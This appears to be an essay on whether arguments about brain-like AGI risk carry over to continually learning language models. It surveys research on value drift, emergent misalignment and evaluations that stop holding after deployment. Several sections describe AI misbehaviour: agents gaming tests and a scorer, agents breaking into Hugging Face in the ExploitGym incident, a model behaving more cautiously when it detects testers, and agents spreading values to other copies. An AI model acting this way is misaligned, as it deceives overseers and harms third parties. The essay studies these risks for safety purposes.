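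The same reader also suggested that a model could judge new experience by its present values, as people often do. An honest bookkeeper who reads about a clever fraud learns to spot one. People also set themselves goals that fit their values, get better at reaching them, and notice when success has harmed something they care about. Byrnes's general objection to keeping "whatever seems right" applies here, because a small error in the model's values would affect how it judged the next experience.

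People keep their values fairly well through decades of learning, which supports the view that the influence of human text could survive continual learning. But in Byrnes's account, human social instincts depend on the steering subsystem, which learning in the cortex doesn't overwrite. A language model has no such separation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights that continual learning updates, with no "firewall" between them.

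The reader also suggested that a model could check its own conduct against the character it started with. If the current model does the checking, its standard can drift along with its behaviour. If the original model does it, Byrnes's objections to a frozen judge apply, and the original may not understand the new ideas it has to assess. These problems don't prove that self-checking would fail. Byrnes admits that the argument is hard to settle because nobody has worked out how the system would learn.

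### How much does new learning damage old abilities?

The toy model assumes that every update reduces the influence of human text at the same rate, whatever the language model is learning. Research on forgetting suggests that the rate varies widely, although most of this research measures skills rather than character.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success, and others by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates answers that someone supplies. The researchers tried dozens of settings, then tested the copies on unrelated tasks such as general knowledge and programming. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those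 trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a lot as they improved at the new task, especially when that task was mathematics.

A small image network helped to explain the difference. It had to learn whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Reinforcement learning works on answers the network already gives, so it can keep the network's existing preference for, say, 4 over 8. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the network towards whichever even digit the labels contain. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the network's new and original answers on the task it was learning, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose labels that minimized this divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

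This is encouraging for everyday work, because a model that can already do a job some of the time can learn to do it reliably without its answers changing much. The box is a harder case, because the original model would almost never have written the ideas that make up a new science.

Later results cast some doubt on the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgot less, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match the predictions of larger ones. They separately varied two factors that earlier comparisons had mixed together, whether the small or the large model generated the practice text and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated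 tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had generated the text. The small models were not doing reinforcement learning, so these results don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' main result, but they suggest that developers can prevent much forgetting just by lowering the learning rate.

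*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring character. Models were first trained to be safe and helpful, then trained on school mathematics. The further they moved from their starting point, the lower they scored on both safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less. Nothing in school mathematics rewards unsafe behaviour, so a model can lose some of its character as a side effect of learning something else.

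### When a little training changes a lot

Some kinds of training change a language model's character much faster than the toy model would suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seemed to learn from what the examples implied about their author as well as from the code.

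Nadaf looked for the source of this effect in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful training. He gave the model the same responses twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and took the difference in its internal activity as a pattern for recklessness. Blocking this pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

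These results come from one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf's fine-tunes on code did not reproduce Betley's contrast. If anything, the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure version.

If Nadaf's explanation is right, the reckless character was already in the model, and the training brought it out rather than diluting the influence of human text. Human text includes the words of cruel and careless people, so a model can become less decent while human text still strongly influences it. A high value of s in the toy model therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that a model's starting point still matters. Its internal activity before narrow fine-tuning, even in the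 version with only pretraining, helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Mixing subjects doesn't necessarily weaken the effect either. When Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects, the model became more broadly misaligned than when all the examples covered one subject.

A model that keeps learning will seldom be trained on deliberately bad examples, but it may be trained on rewards that it learns to cheat. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking, in training similar to an AI company's own, could also make a model misaligned more broadly. This is closer to the danger Byrnes describes, because the model learned the bad behavior by being rewarded for its own actions.

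### What happens to agents that improve themselves?

The closest experiment to the sealed box uses Absolute Zero, a system in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran this training for 200 steps and tested every ten steps how safely the models responded to harmful requests. Safety scores tended to fall as training went on. One model started from a pretrained version without the usual assistant training, so much of its initial restraint presumably came from text. But the models may just have become more likely to attempt whatever anyone asks, which wouldn't make them ruthless.

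Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve software problems and write down strategies from its past attempts. After three rounds, they gave it these notes and asked it for harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The unchanged weights still held the model's text prior, but the notes overrode part of what it had learned in training.

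In another test, Shao and colleagues gave agents invented records of past cases and the ratings that followed. A medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The leading models of the time chose actions like this, which had earned good ratings but harmed someone's interests, in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents would learn such behaviour from real work.

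*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could save what they learned with otherwise identical agents that couldn't. Each worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user with 89 files of emails, appointments, bank records and similar data. The learning agents could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. One wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In later tests, the learning agents finished 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. However, the learning agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the others never behaved unsafely.

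That contrast overstates the difference, because the researchers had searched for task sequences in which only the learning agent failed. Across every task tried during the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 out of 3,435 times (32%) and the others failed 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, although the search kept revising tasks to provoke failures. It suggests that saved lessons make unsafe behaviour moderately more common under pressure.

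All of these experiments are a long way from open-ended learning:

| Experiment | Amount of further learning | How it differs from the sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | One new task | People already know the answers |
| Piskorz and colleagues | 150 training steps | A stronger model supplies the knowledge |
| Nadaf | Up to 375 steps in the runs on code | The training examples are fixed |
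| Shao and colleagues, self-training | 200 steps | The model learns only programming |
| Shao and colleagues, notes | Three rounds | The weights don't change |
| Das and colleagues | Five tasks before each set of tests | The weights don't change |

These studies are better evidence about how quickly a model's behaviour can start to change than about where the change would end. Nobody continued character training during the new learning in the runs described here, so the runs can't show whether that training would have prevented the decline.

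### Three ways goals could change

Dilution is only one way in which a model's goals could change after release. Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays whose authors include Seth Herd, discuss three. The details are in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

The concern closest to Byrnes's argument is that developers lose influence over what a model learns once it is released. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. Afterwards, the model learns from whatever work people give it. Lawyers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. A model that does such jobs could learn similar habits. The essay expresses hope that better character training will help, and suggests that a company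 could give a model a little of this training each day before putting it back to work.

Second, a model might change its goals by thinking about them. Being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, and a model that notices this might decide that one matters more. It might also replace many particular values with a single general principle, which Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*. People do this too. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, so it makes little sense to care greatly about your future self and not at all about others. Similar reasoning could lead a model to care about more beings, or to accept terrible acts for the sake of an extreme theory. A continual learner could keep such a conclusion and act on it later. This could happen even if human influence doesn't fade, since the model could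 find the arguments in human philosophy.

Goals could also spread between copies of a model through shared notes or shared weight updates. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a model that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that recreate those personas elsewhere. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that in experiments with several agents, successful rule-breaking spread quickly among them.

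All three risks are greater if a model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Capping the total change would be like setting a minimum for s in the toy model. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release models without such a cap to the public, but they might use them internally for the hardest research, such as work on cancer. Such research is also the most likely to need open-ended learning.

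Storing what a model learns as text makes changes in its goals easier to notice and undo. But text is easy to copy. An agent whose personality and memories were all in a few files could start another agent like itself without stealing any weights.

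## Which conclusions about brain-like AGI carry over to continually learning language models?

Byrnes predicts several separate failures for brain-like AGI, and a language model that keeps learning may share some of them without sharing the rest. Each failure depends on particular properties of the system, so each needs its own verdict:

| Prediction for brain-like AGI | Does it carry over? | What decides it |
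|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Fully | Developers train both kinds of system on imperfect rewards |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes, and more widely if corrections come late | How soon a reward follows an action |
| Motives that change with learning | If changes can build up without limit | How far developers let the model move from the version they tested |
| Supervisors who fall behind | If nobody can read what the model has learned | Whether the learning is in text or in weights |
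| Ruthlessness by default | Not while imitation dominates, but increasingly as rewards take over | The text prior |

Whether these conclusions carry over doesn't depend on gradient descent or the lack of inborn drives, because rewards can train a system without a cortex or hunger. The text prior matters most for the conclusion about ruthlessness. The other conditions concern timing, storage and limits on change, which developers could set differently for the same model.

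### Rewards still have loopholes

A language model asked for help making paperclips will give ordinary human advice and won't wipe out humanity to make room for factories. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes complains that this has made the old worry about literal-minded AI almost a joke. He still worries about literal-mindedness in brain-like AGI, because its reward function will be computer code, which will shape what the system wants regardless of what the programmers meant.

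Specification gaming carries over in full to language models trained on imperfect rewards. A language model uses what it learned from text to interpret requests, but RLVR changes its weights according to a program's score. Byrnes gives the example of a reward for code that passes its tests, which a system can earn by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. A language model trained on that reward may understand exactly what its users want and still become more likely to cheat. The text prior affects how often the model cheats at the start, but the reward favours cheating either way. Composer's broken tool calls were a small example of specification gaming.

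### When corrections come too late

Byrnes expects goal misgeneralisation to cause little trouble for brain-like AGI, except when actions are irreversible or the system deliberately avoids certain experiences. In other cases, a reward soon corrects a mistaken value. A language model with fixed weights gets no such correction after release, so goal misgeneralisation is a problem for it in more situations than it would be for brain-like AGI.

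Continual learning reduces the problem only if rewards arrive quickly. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each make 20 decisions an hour, and the developer updates the weights every five hours. The copies will make 100,000 decisions before an update can correct a mistaken goal. The bakery's AI bookkeeper gets its first correction after one job, because the owner responds to each job.

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan takes nearly the opposite view from Byrnes in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026). She expects continual learning to make goal misgeneralisation worse, because a model that changes can also change the situations it encounters. For example, if a bookkeeping model gets better at forecasting, the owner may start asking it about loans, where nobody has tested its goals.

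Byrnes and Chan describe two plausible effects of the same learning. New abilities lead a model into unfamiliar situations, and rewards in those situations can correct its behavior. Which effect matters more depends on whether the correction comes before the model does something with serious consequences. If the bookkeeper signs a ruinous loan agreement on its first attempt, a low reward afterwards won't cancel the agreement.

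### Motives that change at work

A language model starts with more decent habits than a brain-like AGI would, so further learning could undo more of them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers an AI that is aligned, or schemes only occasionally, when its developers release it. Updates to its long-term memories might then turn it into a consistent schemer. Byrnes describes a similar change in an AGI that reads a philosophy book. Both systems pass their tests and then learn something that changes their behavior.

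The kind of work a model is trained on also matters. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, a task that rewards a small deception. The essay also suggests that jobs lasting weeks could push a model towards planning for distant outcomes. A model that runs a sales campaign gets much more reward for caring about next month than one trained on five-minute tasks. Byrnes's graver predictions depend on this kind of concern, because he expects a system to resist correction only if it cares about the future beyond its current task.

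If developers cap how much the model can change in total, the prediction carries over in a weaker form. The model may pick up bad habits, but it can't become arbitrarily different from the one they tested. Without a cap, the prediction carries over almost entirely, though the model's human starting point may slow the change or influence its direction.

### Can a supervisor catch up?

Byrnes's objection to using weaker AIs as supervisors depends on the supervised AI having knowledge that its supervisor lacks. A language model can also accumulate such knowledge, but if it keeps the knowledge in notes, a supervisor can read them. At 1,000 tokens of notes per task and ten tasks a day, six months of work produces about 1.8 million tokens. That is a lot for a person to read, but a model with a million-token context window could read it in two parts.

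If Byrnes is right that a model can't learn linear algebra from context alone, a supervisor with fixed weights could read every note about an unfamiliar field and still be unable to judge the supervised model's next decision. It might also accept a bad argument that had changed that model's behaviour. If the learning is in the weights, there are no notes to read, so the supervisor is in much the same position as with a brain-like AGI.

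Developers of language models have the advantage that they can at least begin with supervisors they have some reason to trust. Byrnes thinks today's models are "basically fine" as supervisors, although not competent enough to make a huge difference with powerful AGI. By contrast, he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest.

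### Why test results expire

Developers normally train a language model, freeze its weights, test it and release the version they tested. If the model keeps learning after release, its users get a different version from the one tested. Any system that keeps learning after testing has this problem, whether or not it is brain-like. For example, a spam filter that learns from users' clicks could pass a test in January and block invoices by June.

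The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and gives only limited help with known security flaws. Over the next six months, its behaviour could change in several ways:

- Security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them.
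- Users who object to its refusals often turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

None of this requires an attacker or a bad intention. The article says that an evaluation of such a model has a "half-life". As an invented example, suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging CodeBot's refusals in a way that routine tests miss. If updates are independent, the chance that its refusals are still intact after n updates is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to a half after 693 updates. At Cursor's pace of about 140 updates a month, that takes about five months. Real updates aren't independent, but the example shows how a small risk adds up when updates are frequent.

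Testing the model again after every update would help, but Chan says current tests are too expensive to run continually. A model could also adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed into its training. Chan thinks the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour before release is also too expensive for developers to keep repeating. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can repeat a limited form of this training. But Cursor's tests mainly check for damage to a coding product, and a full safety evaluation is a much larger job.

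The Oxford article applies its argument only to changes in the weights and excludes stored memories, partly because people can delete a harmful document. This exclusion seems to understate the risk from stored memories. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, notes alone made a coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, so testing that agent without its notes would have been badly misleading. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) covers learning in context, in stored text and in the weights.

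They propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would put copies through long periods of simulated use, pause the learning at intervals, and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. They would then use the results to train a program that forecasts how a released copy will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two fundamental obstacles to such forecasts. The system might be chaotic, so that two copies with almost identical experiences behave very differently. Or it might have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the one that a real user's copy settles into. A single example would prove that a system has either problem, but proving that it has neither is much harder. Simulated experience may also be too simple. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that months of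 real work leave memories in which one event leads to another, a history that evaluators would find hard to invent.

Chan draws on neuroscience only when looking for a remedy. She cites research suggesting that the cortex learns quickly only when new information fits existing knowledge, and asks whether AI systems could protect their central beliefs and values in a similar way.

### The price of competence

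Byrnes thinks a pretrained model's niceness is much more often lasting than the kind that would turn to betrayal. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he suggests that RLVR may have an "exchange rate", where developers get a more competent model in exchange for making treachery relatively more common.

The size of this rate matters a great deal. Suppose lasting niceness starts out 99 times as common as treacherous niceness. If each round of training raises the odds of treachery by 10%, treacherous niceness makes up about 2.6% of the total after ten rounds. At 50% per round, it makes up about 37%. Byrnes thinks developers can lower the rate by fixing faulty training environments, but he doesn't know whether they can get it to zero.

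The conclusion that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default doesn't carry over to a language model that still gets most of its behaviour from imitation, because a brain-like AGI wouldn't start with such a favourable ratio of imitation to training on success. The conclusion may carry over to a language model trained much harder on success, but nobody has measured how quickly such a model would lose this advantage.

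### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation, working at OpenAI for a total of six days.

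Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, and that they then spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting the cheats. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the company noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

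The incident is strong evidence that a text prior doesn't prevent specification gaming. The agents' underlying language models had learned from human writing that most people disapprove of breaking into other companies' computers, but the agents still put enormous effort into getting a score without doing the intended work. They also broke into a company that had no part in the test, so a badly protected score can have consequences well beyond the task.

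It is weaker evidence that reward training caused the behaviour. Reinforcement learning could explain the agents' interest in the scorer, since it makes scores matter, but the agents may also have drawn on stories in human text about hackers who attack a contest's scoring system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which has not yet been established.

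The incident also doesn't show that the agents were ruthless in Byrnes's sense. Trying to understand a scorer is a short-term aim, unlike wanting power for years to come. About 500 agents did not join the attack, although some may not have known about it. At least one called another agent's actions malicious and decided not to participate, according to a reader of the LessWrong version who quotes the report. The text prior may therefore have restrained some agents, but too few to prevent the break-in.

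Greenblatt's summary also covers only one week, in which the agents shared discoveries through messages. This was a kind of learning, since it let one agent build on another's work, but it was very different from years of updates to the weights. The incident shows what models with a text prior can already do before such long continual learning begins, but not whether that learning would make them worse.

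The investigators faced the problem of supervision themselves. According to noze, a LessWrong reader, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a supervisor who trusted the records would sometimes have been wrong. The reader also criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms of access.

### Does Byrnes's either-or leave out a middle case?

Byrnes thinks superintelligence will be ruthless by default however language models develop. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, so they never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone eventually builds superintelligence another way. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models past that limit, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first but says it hardly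 matters which happens, because both lead to the same danger.

Two separate properties are involved here. A system can learn more from rewards or more from imitation, and its learning can be limited or open-ended:

| Main source of behaviour | Limited learning | Open-ended learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A chatbot that saves notes | Impossible, according to Byrnes |
| Both imitation and rewards | Composer | The disputed case |
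| Rewards | MuZero | Brain-like AGI |

Byrnes's either-or covers only the right-hand column, because he thinks only open-ended learning can lead to superintelligence. It leaves out systems like Composer, which combine imitation with rewards but learn within limits. Such systems already exist and could do serious harm without inventing a new science. Byrnes doesn't deny this. In early 2026, he told Liron, host of the Doom Debates podcast, that language models couldn't wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves, but that he was glad for others to work on their dangers.

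Liron once expected an AI told to make a cup of coffee to go on to optimise the universe. He was surprised that a coding agent could do hours of skilled work and then stop and wait for the next command. His experience suggests that a system can plan quite well without becoming ruthless. The incident at Hugging Face a few months later suggests that this restraint can fail.

The disputed case is a language model with open-ended learning that keeps some human influence. Byrnes's own view of motives allows for such a model, since he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that even a superintelligence could be an "impure" consequentialist, which would care about how it acts as well as about results. For example, a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses her intelligence to be one, rather than treating friendship as a rule and searching for loopholes.

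Byrnes considers three arguments that such preferences would disappear:

- *Purely consequentialist AIs would outcompete the others.* He thinks an impure one could become powerful enough to stop rivals from appearing at all.
- *When an AI reflected on its preferences, the consequentialist ones would defeat the rest.* He thinks this is probably wrong or exaggerated, but isn't certain.
- *Training selects whatever earns the most reward, and pure pursuit of reward earns the most.* He finds this one "real and scary" for brain-like AGI, because developers usually reward only behaviour.

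So the second half of the either-or depends mainly on the argument about training. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks character training could produce AIs that resemble very good scientists and entrepreneurs, who pursue ambitious goals but avoid anything that could be very dangerous. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* starts instead from brain-like AGI and asks why developers couldn't add a lot of imitation to it. Human brains may not learn that way, but a machine with a similar algorithm could perhaps learn both ways.

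The either-or therefore omits a logically possible middle case. Byrnes could reply that this case is unstable, because open-ended learning would weaken the human influence until only the objective remained. No experiment has yet tested this prediction about training. He also claims only that ruthlessness is the default without new techniques. Character training already exists, but nobody has shown that its effects would last through open-ended learning, so he could reasonably count a version whose effects did last as a new technique.

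### If language models fall short, how far away is the alternative?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if language models can never become AGI, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is too distant to worry about. He asks how new the paradigm that replaces them would have to be. He lists six landmarks on the way to today's models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and arranges AI systems in a kind of evolutionary tree. A successor that shared most of these landmarks might need only one or two more discoveries.

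Alexander's argument is about timing, but his tree also helps with the separate safety question of how much of language models' decency a successor would inherit. A successor that branched off after developers began pretraining on human text might keep the text prior, and with it some of the reassurance that comes from imitation. One that branched off earlier might lose both. Byrnes expects a much bigger change than the one from older language networks to transformers, so his brain-like AGI would be on an early branch.

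Herd, who is working on the disputed middle case, thinks developers can probably align agents built from language models until they are about as competent and autonomous as a person, after which "it gets really dicey". He would combine several methods, mostly without reinforcement learning for alignment, and make following instructions the agent's central goal so that people could keep correcting it. He suspects other kinds of AGI would be much harder to align, partly because they wouldn't think in English that people can read.

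Herd acknowledges that his plan to make AGI follow instructions doesn't help once an AGI has escaped human control, and that it would let a selfish person use the AGI to seize power. He puts the risk of human extinction in the 50% range, while Byrnes told Liron that he would say 90% if he had to pick a number. Herd's estimate is lower, but it still gives little reason for calm about language models. His plan also depends on developers' choices, since an agent aligned without reinforcement learning could still learn bad habits if a company later trained it on profits.

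### Why a remedy may not travel with its risk

Byrnes and Herd foresee many of the same failures but would prevent them in different ways. Byrnes told Liron that he wants to make reinforcement learners non-ruthless without relying only on imitation. He thinks evolution built human compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and hopes to work out what a similar reward function for AGI should contain.

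That remedy assumes that rewards build a system's behaviour from scratch. In a brain-like AGI, the code for compassion would supply its main reason to care about people. In a language model, the same code would act on habits the model had already learned from text. It might strengthen some of those habits, duplicate others or conflict with them, and nobody knows how it would interact with the rest of the training. The problem of specification gaming carries over fully to language models, but this remedy would need a new design. Its value would depend on how far rewards had replaced imitation as the source of the model's behaviour.

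Character training has the opposite limitation because it relies on patterns in human text, which a brain-like AGI that learned only from rewards wouldn't have to build on. Such an AGI could learn what a promise to be honest meant, but writing one wouldn't make it more likely to be honest.

The same contrast appears in how strongly each system can be trained on reward. Training a language model too hard on an RLHF reward model's scores can make it repeat one word over and over. A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state, protects both its abilities and its good behavior. Byrnes argues that the same limit would keep a brain-like AGI from becoming competent, because it needs strong reward training to do so. But without the limit, the AGI could become very good at pursuing whatever the reward scores had not ruled out.

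Some remedies are useful even where the risk is small. Byrnes wants brain-like AGI to care about how it pursues its goals because he expects it to be ruthless otherwise. A language model that mostly imitates people isn't ruthless by default, but developers can still teach it to care about this fairly easily, since human writing is full of people who keep promises even when it hurts them. It would make sense to do this early, before heavier reward training makes the risk more serious.

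Continual learning can also take away a safeguard that works for language models today. Developers sometimes remove dangerous information from the pretraining text, which makes it harder to train the model for harmful purposes later. A model with fixed weights can look up only a limited amount of what was removed. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, a model that keeps learning could acquire the missing information after release. Someone could even teach it one harmless-looking piece at a time. Developers could also filter what the model learns in use, but they would have to recognise each piece as part of something dangerous.
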